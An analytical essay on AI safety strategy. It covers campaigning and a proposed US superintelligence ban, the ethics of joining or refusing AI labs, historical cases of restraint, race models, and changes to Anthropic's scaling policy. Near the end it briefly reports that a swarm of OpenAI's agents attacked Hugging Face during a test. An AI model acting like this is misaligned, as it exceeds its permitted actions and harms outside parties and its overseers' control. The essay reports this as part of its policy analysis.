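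Mass campaigning is fairly new to AI safety, and the people who worry most about AI disagree about whether campaigning helps. In 2025 activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike against superintelligence. Michael Trazzi, who fasted outside Google DeepMind's London offices for a week, told Transformer that a company can ignore a one-day protest. Later that year OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat that an activist had allegedly made. PauseAI and the more confrontational group Stop AI condemned violence.

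The writer Anton Leicht fears a broad movement would adopt crude slogans and make reasonable safety groups look like cranks. Cathy Rogers, who studies protest movements at Social Change Lab, thinks experts underestimate the public. She gives the example of Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads. The public disliked them, but more moderate groups then won policy changes on home insulation. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK takes hope from the campaign against the slave trade. That campaign took twenty years to win its first major law and another three decades to end slavery in the British Empire, which would be too slow for anyone who expects superintelligence soon.

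The most far-reaching American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538). According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version would permanently ban AI that surpasses people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. Until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules, the bill would also stop companies from training or modifying any system that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train. That limit is ten times higher than the draft treaty's.

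Under the bill, individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years and companies could face what it calls a "corporate death penalty", according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence elsewhere.

Several current employees of AI companies support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Their statements are evidence against the claim that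 people who join AI companies can no longer help oppose the technology, though we don't know how many of their colleagues agree but keep quiet.

Neither version of the bill had left committee by late November, and both will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027 unless their sponsors reintroduce them. The Democrats will then control both chambers. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause and a ban at the top of their agenda. On 2 December, Sanders called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech covered by Mint's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI A National Emergency On U.S. Senate Floor* (2026).

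The new majority may be too small to override a presidential veto, which takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) count at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the majority. Trump prefers voluntary commitments, and the Associated Press expects supporters of limits to face a difficult fight.

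People can be concerned about AI without supporting a halt. More than half of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate. Towns and counties also voted on about 45 measures concerning data centres and passed about 33 that restricted them. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, attributes those votes mainly to electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure.

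### Leaving the work to people who worry less

Joiners reply that if worried people refuse, the companies will hire people who worry less. A commenter on Ellen's post argued that the safety-washing would continue, slightly less effectively. Colleagues' beliefs tend to converge, so a company where somebody keeps arguing persuasively that the technology could kill everyone will take the danger more seriously than one where nobody does. The commenter would even encourage worried people to take jobs making AI more capable. Managers expect warnings from the safety team, and may find it harder to dismiss warnings from an engineer who is building the system.

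Refusers answer that this argument rests on assumptions joiners have to show are true. Rogero identifies three: the recruit won't be better than the replacement at making AI more capable, will be better at making it safe, and couldn't do more useful work elsewhere. He grants that the first may be true but wouldn't want humanity's future to depend on his not being too good at his job. The second fails if the company ignores inconvenient findings or uses them to sell its products. He rejects the third because many policymakers are privately worried and a crisis can change policy quickly.

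Rogero also doubts that new recruits could raise the alarm. Companies will probably reserve their most sensitive information for senior staff, some of whom already say privately that they would speak out. A whistleblower usually gets one chance, because the company can then keep that person away from sensitive work. And if the danger grows gradually, the evidence may never be clear enough at any one time to convince outsiders.

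People who refuse to join also have to show that refusing makes a difference. The argument that refusing deprives the companies of talent applies only to people the companies would have hired. If several hundred qualified people refuse and the companies wanted only ten, the other refusals take no talent from the companies. Those refusals could still help the opposition, but only if the people publicly explain why they refused or do useful work elsewhere.

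## Whether it would be built anyway

People who join a dangerous project usually believe it will go ahead with or without them. Many of the physicists who started work on the atomic bomb believed Germany would build one if they didn't. Historians now know enough about the German programme to check whether they were right.

### The fear of a German bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered at the end of 1938 that uranium atoms can split. By February 1939 Joseph Rotblat, a young physicist in Warsaw, had worked out that one splitting atom could set off others fast enough to cause an enormous explosion. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalled trying to push the idea out of his mind because he didn't think it was a scientist's job to make weapons of mass destruction. But he kept worrying that German scientists might not share his scruples.

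Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, had the same worry, and in August 1939 he got Albert Einstein to sign a letter about it to President Roosevelt. Its evidence about Germany was thin. Einstein (1939) wrote that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and that a senior official's son was attached to a Berlin institute where scientists were repeating some of the American work. He described bombs as conceivable but "much less certain" than a chain reaction (reprinted in Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

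The following March, two refugees in Britain, Frisch and Peierls (1940), made a much stronger case that a bomb was possible. *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* estimated that about a pound of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,000 tons of dynamite. They argued that German scientists could read the same published data, so Germany might already be working on such a bomb. No shelter could protect a city from it, and the best reply would be to threaten Germany with a similar one. Separating the uranium would take several months even if all went well, so Britain would be too late if it waited for proof of a German bomb. They therefore wanted production to start at once, even if Britain never meant to attack anyone with the bomb. They thought it would kill so many civilians that Britain might not want to use it.

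Hardly any news from Germany could have rebutted this argument. Frisch and Peierls admitted that they had no information that anyone else had thought of the idea. But they believed a separation plant could be too small to attract attention, so a failure to find one would not have been reassuring. They badly underestimated the size. The Americans eventually needed one of the largest buildings in the world as a separation plant, and the Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of uranium.

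### What the German scientists had done

Germany began a uranium project in 1939. Walker writes in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024), the most detailed recent history, that the project mattered because of how other countries perceived it. While the German army was winning quickly, it didn't need new weapons, and the research had a low priority. Walker writes that when the war slowed down in the winter of 1941–42, the authorities reviewed the work and concluded that Germany couldn't make atomic bombs in time to affect the outcome. The scientists continued their research, partly because the Americans seemed to be doing the same.

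The Americans made the opposite decision within months. In a review of Mark Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, Reed (2025) describes the period from autumn 1941 to mid-1942 as the turning point for both programmes. American officials expected a long war in which atomic weapons could be decisive, so they expanded their project just as Germany gave up hope of a wartime bomb. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that German bombs might be falling in 1943. He had no intelligence about the German programme and assumed the Germans knew whatever the Americans knew. When the war ended, German scientists still hadn't built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction.

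Some German physicists later suggested that they had refused to build a bomb. In the summer of 1945 the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house with microphones hidden in the walls. After news of Hiroshima arrived, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker told the others that the physicists had failed because, on principle, they didn't want to succeed. Otto Hahn, who had helped discover fission, didn't believe him, and another detainee, Erich Bagge, called the claim absurd. Werner Heisenberg also gave a more ordinary reason, that nobody would have had the "moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 workers in the spring of 1942.

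So the German case is poor evidence that refusal works, but better evidence that a government can decide a terrible weapon costs too much.

Walker finds it hard to imagine the United States spending so much on such a futuristic weapon without credible reports of a German project, or the Soviet Union making a comparable effort without the American one. If he is right, people who joined because they thought the bomb was coming anyway were a large part of the reason it was ready in 1945. Nobody can test this judgement. Scientists in several countries understood fission by 1940, and one of those countries would probably have built a bomb eventually. But a delay of a year or two could have pushed the first one into peacetime.

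### Why the project continued

By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German atomic programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he couldn't treat this as final while any real doubt remained. In February Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told a few congressmen that the United States was probably in a race with Germany, but by June he was describing the race in the past tense.

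A team of scientists and soldiers called Alsos followed the Allied armies across Europe to find out for certain whether Germany had atomic weapons. Its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, recalls in *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* (Quinn, 2014) that papers captured at Strasbourg in November 1944, eight months before the first American test, proved that Germany had none and was far behind on reactors. Groves seems to have kept some doubts until the following spring, when the Allies had seized the German laboratories and their staff.

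By then the project no longer depended on the threat of a German bomb. Its leaders were thinking about Japan, which had no atomic bomb to deter. Factories that had taken years to build were about to produce enough material for a weapon.

Rotblat came to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, early in 1944. When he saw how much effort the Americans were making and how far they still had to go, he realised that Germany was very unlikely to build a bomb first. He stayed because he couldn't rule out a German shortcut. In March he heard Groves remark over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies and losing thousands of soldiers a day. Late in the year he learned that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, and he asked to leave. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

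Forty years later Rotblat (1985), in *Leaving the bomb project*, explained why colleagues who had also joined out of fear of Germany didn't go with him. The reason he heard most often was curiosity, because they wanted to see whether their calculations were right before they joined any debate about the bomb's use. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and put off the debate until peacetime. Others agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat considered all of these people a minority with a social conscience, and thought most scientists on the project were content to let others decide what to do with their work. (Some of those who stayed did try to influence how the government used the bomb.)

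Rotblat's own story may be more complicated than it sounds. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports biographer Andrew Brown's view that the British partly pushed Rotblat out. He was still a Polish citizen, and a quarrel with Groves over French scientists gave the head of the British team a reason to send home anyone who wasn't British. Rotblat himself warned readers that he had left out personal matters that weren't unimportant. He had also stayed for about eight months after the remark that shocked him.

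Marnham, in *Shadow of the Bomb*, notes that Max Born, Lise Meitner and a few other leading physicists had refused to work on the bomb, but Rotblat was the only scientist who left Los Alamos on learning that the German danger had passed. His departure probably didn't delay the bomb by a day. It also didn't warn anyone, because the security officers made him promise not to discuss his reasons, and he told people he was worried about his wife in Poland.

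Rotblat would have been much harder to replace five years earlier. In 1940 only a handful of people had seen how to make a bomb and were trying to persuade a government to build one. By late 1944 the project employed more than 100,000 people and had spent most of its budget. The claim that the bomb was coming anyway was therefore weaker when Frisch and Peierls relied on it than when Rotblat stopped relying on it. Einstein said in 1947, according to Time, that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail to build a bomb.

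### Research that scientists chose to stop

Biologists have stopped dangerous work more than once, and at an earlier stage. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* about recombinant DNA, then a new technique for joining genes from different organisms. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would put genes from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours, into bacteria that might spread them. Berg had already postponed his own experiment with a monkey virus after another scientist objected.

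As far as anyone knows, the pause held. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide what should replace it. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safety measures for experiments judged more dangerous, and to keep a few experiments off limits. For riskier experiments, scientists would use weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory. The American government turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them later, as evidence accumulated that most of the work was safer than people had feared.

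Berg and his colleagues were the leading users of the technique they wanted to pause, so joiners can cite Asilomar as easily as refusers can. The pause also lasted only about seven months and cost nobody much money. In *Nature* in 2008, Berg warned that scientists have to act while most of them still work for public institutions, because it is too late once companies dominate a field.

The call to avoid mirror life came even earlier in a technology's development. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and living things nearly always use the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that the natural predators of bacteria might be unable to eat it. It could spread through people, animals and plants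 with little to stop it. They thought nobody could make one for at least a decade, and recommended that nobody try unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. Kate Adamala, one of the 38, had been working towards a mirror cell but gave it up.

The mirror-life scientists didn't object to making individual mirror molecules, some of which could be useful as drugs. Researchers and companies could therefore keep most of the likely benefits, which made the request much easier to accept. It is too soon to know whether everyone will comply.

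Governments have sometimes given up weapons they already had. The United States had been developing biological weapons since 1943, and had tested some of them at sea, when President Nixon renounced them in November 1969. The military then destroyed its stockpile. American officials doubted that such unpredictable weapons would be much use in battle, and nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. As a strong country, the United States also had good reason not to invent weapons that would help weaker ones. The biologist Matthew Meselson, who had pressed for the decision, argued that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

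### Tempting technologies that went slowly

A sceptic could reply that these people gave up things they hardly wanted. Researchers at AI Impacts therefore looked for technologies that people had strong reasons to pursue but didn't pursue, or pursued only slowly. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) summarises three of their cases.

Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight might prevent $1–10 trillion a year of damage from global warming, for about a thousandth of that amount, but opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented almost all outdoor research. In the United States, safety rules have made nuclear power plants about ten times more expensive to build. Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought covid vaccines forward by more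 than a month, but researchers ran the first one for covid only after regulators had approved several vaccines tested in the usual way.

Each delay tended to prolong itself. Builders of nuclear plants had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. Opponents of atmospheric experiments on reflecting sunlight say that nobody has shown the method to be safe, but showing that would require experiments. A taboo can also break suddenly. After Paul Crutzen, a prestigious climate scientist, published a paper on the method in 2006, the number of papers about it rose more than twentyfold in two years.

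Korzekwa's main doubt is whether those who could have developed these technologies stood to gain much themselves. Society would have gained a great deal, but a drug company couldn't have kept most of the value of an earlier vaccine, and no firm could charge the whole world for a cooler climate. The table gives a rough comparison with AI.

| Technology | Profit for whoever builds it | Military value | Ease of detection |
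|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA (1974) | Little at the time | Little at the time | Low, but scientists followed one another's work |
| Biological weapons (United States, 1969) | Little | Limited for a nuclear power | Low |
| Mirror bacteria | Little beyond what mirror molecules offer | Low, since they could infect the user's own people | Low, but few laboratories could make them |
| Reflecting sunlight | Hard to collect | Low | High for large-scale use |
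| Nuclear power | Moderate | Indirect, through plutonium | High |
| Human challenge trials | Some savings for drug companies | None | High, since researchers need approval and volunteers |
| Frontier AI | Very high | High | High for large computing centres, low for what they run |

None of these cases combines large private profits with high military value, as AI does. It is also far too late for a few respected scientists to make AI taboo, because many people have already built careers on it. Inspectors can recognise a nuclear plant early in its construction, but Korzekwa points out that a data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine. He adds that two nuclear plants are about twice as dangerous as one, whereas a single AI system might endanger everybody, so a ban on AI might have to work better than nuclear regulation ever has.

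These differences make restraint harder for AI, but still possible, because governments could restrict the supply of chips. They never had a similar point of control with bacteria.

### The Soviet weapons programme

Biological weapons also provide the best argument that somebody will always go ahead. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling such weapons, and then enlarged its programme. Much of the new work went on inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. The whole programme came to employ tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including plague, anthrax and smallpox, and made some bacteria resistant to antibiotics.

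The treaty did not provide for inspectors. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. American intelligence agencies suspected the truth but knew little about the size of the Soviet programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

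The Soviet Union broke the convention and ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, even though the United States, its main rival, had actually ended its own. This is the part of the history that most weakens the case for halting AI.

But like the Los Alamos physicists who feared a German bomb, Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist, had been racing a rival that had already dropped out. He recalled in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had assumed the Americans were lying about giving up their weapons. He changed his mind in late 1991, when he toured the old American sites and found no weapons programme. Honest inspection might have removed one excuse for the Soviet programme, although Soviet leaders had other reasons to want the weapons.

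It also doesn't follow that the United States should have kept its own programme. Its nuclear weapons still deterred an attack, and more American research might have produced new diseases for Soviet scientists to copy. People can sometimes refuse to build a weapon even when others go ahead, but they need another way to protect themselves. It isn't clear what that would be against a much more capable AI.

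### George's job

Even if a project is certain to go ahead, someone still has to decide whether to help. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known example in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, can't find a job. He has poor health and small children, and his wife is under strain from supporting the family. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that a keener chemist would otherwise take the post and speed up the research.

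If only results matter, George should obviously take the job. Williams objected that this reasoning treats George's deepest convictions as just another preference, when they are part of what makes his life his own. He also objected that it makes George as responsible for what the keener chemist would do as for what he does himself. Joiners may answer that by refusing, George protects his own conscience while other people suffer the consequences. But taking the job helps only if George does it worse than the other candidate would, which is the weakness Rogero saw in his own case.

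Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He imagined 100 villagers, each with a bowl of 100 beans for lunch. A hundred bandits arrive, and each eats one villager's lunch. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager can tell the difference any one bandit makes, but the villagers all go as hungry as before. Glover concluded that a tiny share of a harm still counts.

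This is a good reply to an engineer who says that she is only one of thousands. It is a weaker reply to someone who would be replaced, because then the beans would disappear whatever that person did. Derek Parfit discussed a closer case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither gunman makes a difference to whether the victim dies, yet it would be absurd to say that neither did wrong. Parfit argued that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

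The parallel with a job isn't exact, because the runner-up for Ana's post hasn't done anything yet. But Parfit's approach shows why she might ask what would happen if everyone like her refused, as well as what would happen if she alone refused.

Suppose that Ana's refusal would delay the laboratory by 20 days unless it found a replacement, and that it has a 95% chance of finding one. The expected delay is 5% of 20 days, or one day. Now suppose that 100 people with her skills refuse similar jobs together, and the chance of replacing each of them falls to 50%. The expected delay rises to ten days per person. If the delays add up, the field loses an expected 1,000 days of work. If each person had considered only their own refusal, their estimates would have added up to 100 days.

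The average also understates how much the last refusal matters. If the chance of finding a replacement falls evenly as more people refuse, 99 refusals cause about 981 days of delay and 100 cause 1,000. The hundredth refusal therefore adds about 19 days, compared with an average of 10, because it also makes the other 99 jobs harder to fill.

Ana can't produce these figures by herself. If nobody follows her, she has gained one day, and she could easily do more good than that as a careful head of containment. Her refusal is worth much more if she finds the other 99 first. Berg's 1974 letter did roughly this by asking everyone who could do the experiments to stop at the same time, so that no laboratory had to worry about losing a discovery to another.

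## Whether a careful developer slows or speeds the race

A careful new AI company can still raise the total danger if the competition it adds makes the other companies hurry. Researchers began to study under what conditions this would happen before there was much of a race to observe.

### A model of rival teams

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of skill and chooses a level of precaution from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its level of precaution, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of precaution is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a team that wins with a level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

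How much risk a team will take depends partly on how much it minds a rival succeeding, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. An enmity of 0 means the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and an enmity of 1 means it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Whether a careful developer slows or speeds the race also depends on how much a team can gain by cutting corners. In the model, each team's skill is a random number between 0 and a maximum called μ. If μ is 2, the best possible team leads the worst by two points, and dropping every precaution is worth one point. Cutting corners helps less as μ grows.

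In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. Suppose that all *n* teams take precautions *s*, and one of them considers taking slightly fewer. If it cuts its precautions by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* times the enmity *e*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it is now more likely, by ε, to cause a disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

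*s* × *e* / μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

If the answer is above 1, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise, doubling the number of teams halves the precautions, because a team that will probably lose anyway gives up less by being reckless.

The table shows the chance of disaster when enmity is 1 and μ is 2, worked out from the formulas in the paper.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
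|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's skill | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge raises the danger because a team that learns it is weak can hope to win only by taking fewer precautions. If all the teams' skills are public, the strongest team can be careful and still expect to win only when no other team is close behind. Halving the enmity between teams cuts the danger for five uninformed teams from 60% to 20%.

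Extra competitors don't always add danger. If teams know only their own skill, and skill matters much more than recklessness, only weak teams take risks, and with many teams the winner is rarely a weak one. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ of 6, the risk is about 2% for two teams and 0.5% for five. Armstrong and colleagues still thought it would usually help to encourage teams to merge. OpenAI promised something similar in its 2018 charter, saying that if a careful rival came close to human-level AI first, it would stop competing with that rival and help it. OpenAI would presumably decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough.

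All the teams in the model start with the same attitude to safety, so it can't directly show what happens when a more careful team joins. The teams also choose their precautions once, without watching how their rivals behave.

### An experiment with repeated choices

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), released in July, reports on an experiment in which people could watch and respond to each other. The 338 participants, recruited online, played in pairs, each running an imaginary company. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe development moved a company forward one step, while Unsafe development moved it one and a half steps and also earned more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, for an average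 of nine rounds. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 units of the game's currency.

Each unsafe choice raised the chance that a winner would lose everything earned in the game. The researchers capped this risk at 10%, 60% or 90% for different pairs. With a 60% cap, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds would have a 40% chance of losing everything.

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions, and both failed. Players chose Unsafe about as often with a 60% cap as with a 90% cap, and their willingness to gamble in a separate task didn't predict what they did in the race. The researchers then searched the data for other patterns. Those findings are weaker evidence, because a search like this will turn up some patterns by chance.

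The clearest pattern was imitation. When the race was level and a player had just chosen Safe, seeing the opponent choose Unsafe nearly doubled the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

The finding in the paper's title is less certain. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, enough to turn a 50% chance into 57%. This result was barely statistically significant in one of the two full analyses (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates suggest the opposite, that those who were ahead took slightly more risks.

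The game also leaves out much of what makes an AI race dangerous. A player who took risks could lose only their own winnings, whereas a company that causes a disaster may harm people who had no part in the race. Players couldn't negotiate, and they had no regulator or reputation to worry about. Every race had exactly two players, so the experiment can't show whether adding a competitor makes the others more reckless. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that one player's choice may not have caused the other's next move, since both depend on everything that happened earlier. (The Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, gave Han funding for the research.)

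If AI companies behave like these players, a careful newcomer might lead its rivals to imitate its caution, or to take more risks if it pulls ahead of them.

### How much a careful company can afford to provoke its rivals

As an invented example, suppose that a win by any of the existing companies carries a 20% chance of disaster. A careful company then enters the race, with a 25% chance of winning and a 10% chance of disaster if it wins. If the others carry on as before, its entry lowers the total risk by 2.5 percentage points, to 17.5% (0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 20%).

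If the extra competition raises the rivals' risk by *x* percentage points, the total risk becomes 17.5 + 0.75*x* percent, because the rivals win three-quarters of the time. This stays below 20% only if *x* is less than about 3.3. If competition also makes the careful company hurry, raising its own risk to 15%, the limit falls to about 1.7. If the rivals copy its safeguards, *x* is negative. A 5-point fall in the rivals' risk, with the careful company's own risk still at 10%, would lower the total to 13.75%.

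A newcomer that is twice as safe as everyone else can still do harm overall if it makes the others slightly less safe. How much their risk can rise before the harm outweighs the benefit depends heavily on the newcomer's chance of winning. The limit is only half a percentage point if that chance is 5%, and ten points if it is 50%. A careful company that accepts this calculation has a good reason to try to take the lead, but doing so may also be the surest way to make its rivals hurry.

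The sum leaves out time. If each extra year of safety research would reduce everybody's risk by two points, a newcomer that brought the decisive moment forward by 15 months would cancel the original benefit of 2.5 points. The sum also leaves out where the newcomer's staff come from. If careful people leave an existing company to start a new one, as Anthropic's founders did, the company they left may become less careful, and *x* should include that effect too.

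Nobody can measure *x* directly, but there is some evidence of how AI companies have reacted to one another.

### Google after ChatGPT

By 2022 Google had capable chatbots but had kept them from the general public, partly because they said false and offensive things that could damage its reputation. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Within weeks Google's managers had declared a "code red", according to the New York Times. The newspaper reported in January that Google planned to speed up its safety reviews and "recalibrate" the risk it would accept. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, and merged its two main AI research groups in April. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google that he wanted people to know "that we made them dance".

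This is the best evidence that a new developer can make an older one hurry, but it concerns product releases more than the safety of very powerful systems. Google would probably have released a chatbot eventually. ChatGPT itself caused no catastrophe, but Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* reported in 2023 that critics thought harmless chatbots still "burn timeline", because they use up the years that remain before AI becomes dangerous.

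Anthropic held Claude back in the summer of 2022, which probably delayed Google's panic by a few months at most, since OpenAI started the race anyway. Anthropic didn't announce its decision at the time, so its rivals had no example to follow. By July 2023 it was competing with them for the public. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* reported that only users Anthropic approved could try the first Claude, but anyone could use the second.

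### Who copied the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic gave its rivals an example to follow when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on those that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg report, a level 2 model might explain how to make a biological weapon, but not reliably or in more detail than a web search. A level 3 model could seriously help someone with basic technical knowledge. Each higher level required stronger safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous faster than it could make them safe.

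The policy affected at least one release. In February 2025, Anthropic was about to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet when its safety staff warned Amodei that the model might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were rushing out models, and Amodei was closing an investment that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He told the staff to take the time they needed, without knowing how long the tests would take. He called the decision painful. After almost a week of tests, the staff decided that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Infobae reports that Anthropic released it slightly late.

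OpenAI published a similar policy in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. This looks like the race to the top that Amodei had hoped for, but there are other explanations. A testing group now called METR had helped to develop the idea and was urging several companies to adopt it. The British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit on AI in November 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish policies before the third, in Paris in February 2025. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs that month. A company might also adopt a voluntary policy to try to avoid a stricter law.

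The dates suggest that Anthropic's example mattered most to OpenAI, which followed within three months, and that the promise to governments mattered most to the companies that came later. Both may be true, because officials found it easier to ask for such policies once one company had provided an example.

A rival can also copy the form of a policy without making it equally strict. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) committed the company to safeguards before releasing any model with "High" capability in certain dangerous fields, and during development as well for models with "Critical" capability. But OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. This resembles the imitation in the experiment, because one company's unsafe choice could permit another company to make one.

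Companies also copy each other's products quickly. Anthropic released Claude Code, a tool that writes software, in February 2025. OpenAI released a similar tool in April and Google in June, although both were probably already working on the idea. Rivals that copy a careful company's safeguards may also copy whatever makes it competitive, which can raise *x* again.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

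Anthropic's policy also became less strict as its models improved. In 2023 it had promised to define safety level 4 by the time it reached level 3, so that it would know the next danger in advance. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards. Obsolete's *Exclusive: Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the policy then in force didn't define level 4 as the original had promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 version outdated. Anthropic later said it did have capability thresholds for level 4, but Obsolete replied that the original had also promised early-warning tests. A document linked from Anthropic's website discussed the change, but the main list of changes didn't mention it.

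The largest change came on 24 February 2026, with the third full version of the policy. Anthropic had promised to stop training if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its rivals did. It no longer promises to stop when it lacks a significant lead over them.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests had often produced unclear results, so it couldn't show the public when a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. Governments had passed fewer safety laws than it had expected and had become more interested in economic competition. Some of the strictest safeguards, such as protecting a model from theft by the most capable foreign governments, might be impossible for one company without help. And if a careful company paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole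 industry should do, and requires regular public reports on risk.

The last of these reasons fits the worked example. If the careful company stops, its chance of winning falls to zero and the total risk returns to 20%, or higher if its rivals don't slow down again. But this was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. By 2026 Anthropic had less hope that rivals and governments would follow its example, and so less reason to bind itself. The original promise had shown rivals that Anthropic would stop even if they didn't. Under the new policy, whether it holds back depends on how close behind they are.

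A race to the top also became harder to tell from an ordinary race. A company that strengthens its safeguards when its rivals do and relaxes them when its rivals won't follow is reacting to competition in both cases.

### Slowing down in 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called on the whole industry to slow down. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't act in the world or deceive people in any serious way, and researchers would have had little use for the extra time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. He now thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers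 used it well.

He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and companies agree on limits to the speed of progress, and that the United States seek an agreement with China. Anthropic committed itself only to the first.

Alberto describes the response to Amodei's plan in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would also let in independent evaluators. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. Some readers thought Amodei was advertising Anthropic before it sold shares to the public.

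Altman's promise is the strongest recent evidence for a race to the top, because letting outsiders into a company is expensive and risks exposing its secrets. But in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks neither company has given evaluators all the access it promised, partly because both want to protect their intellectual property.

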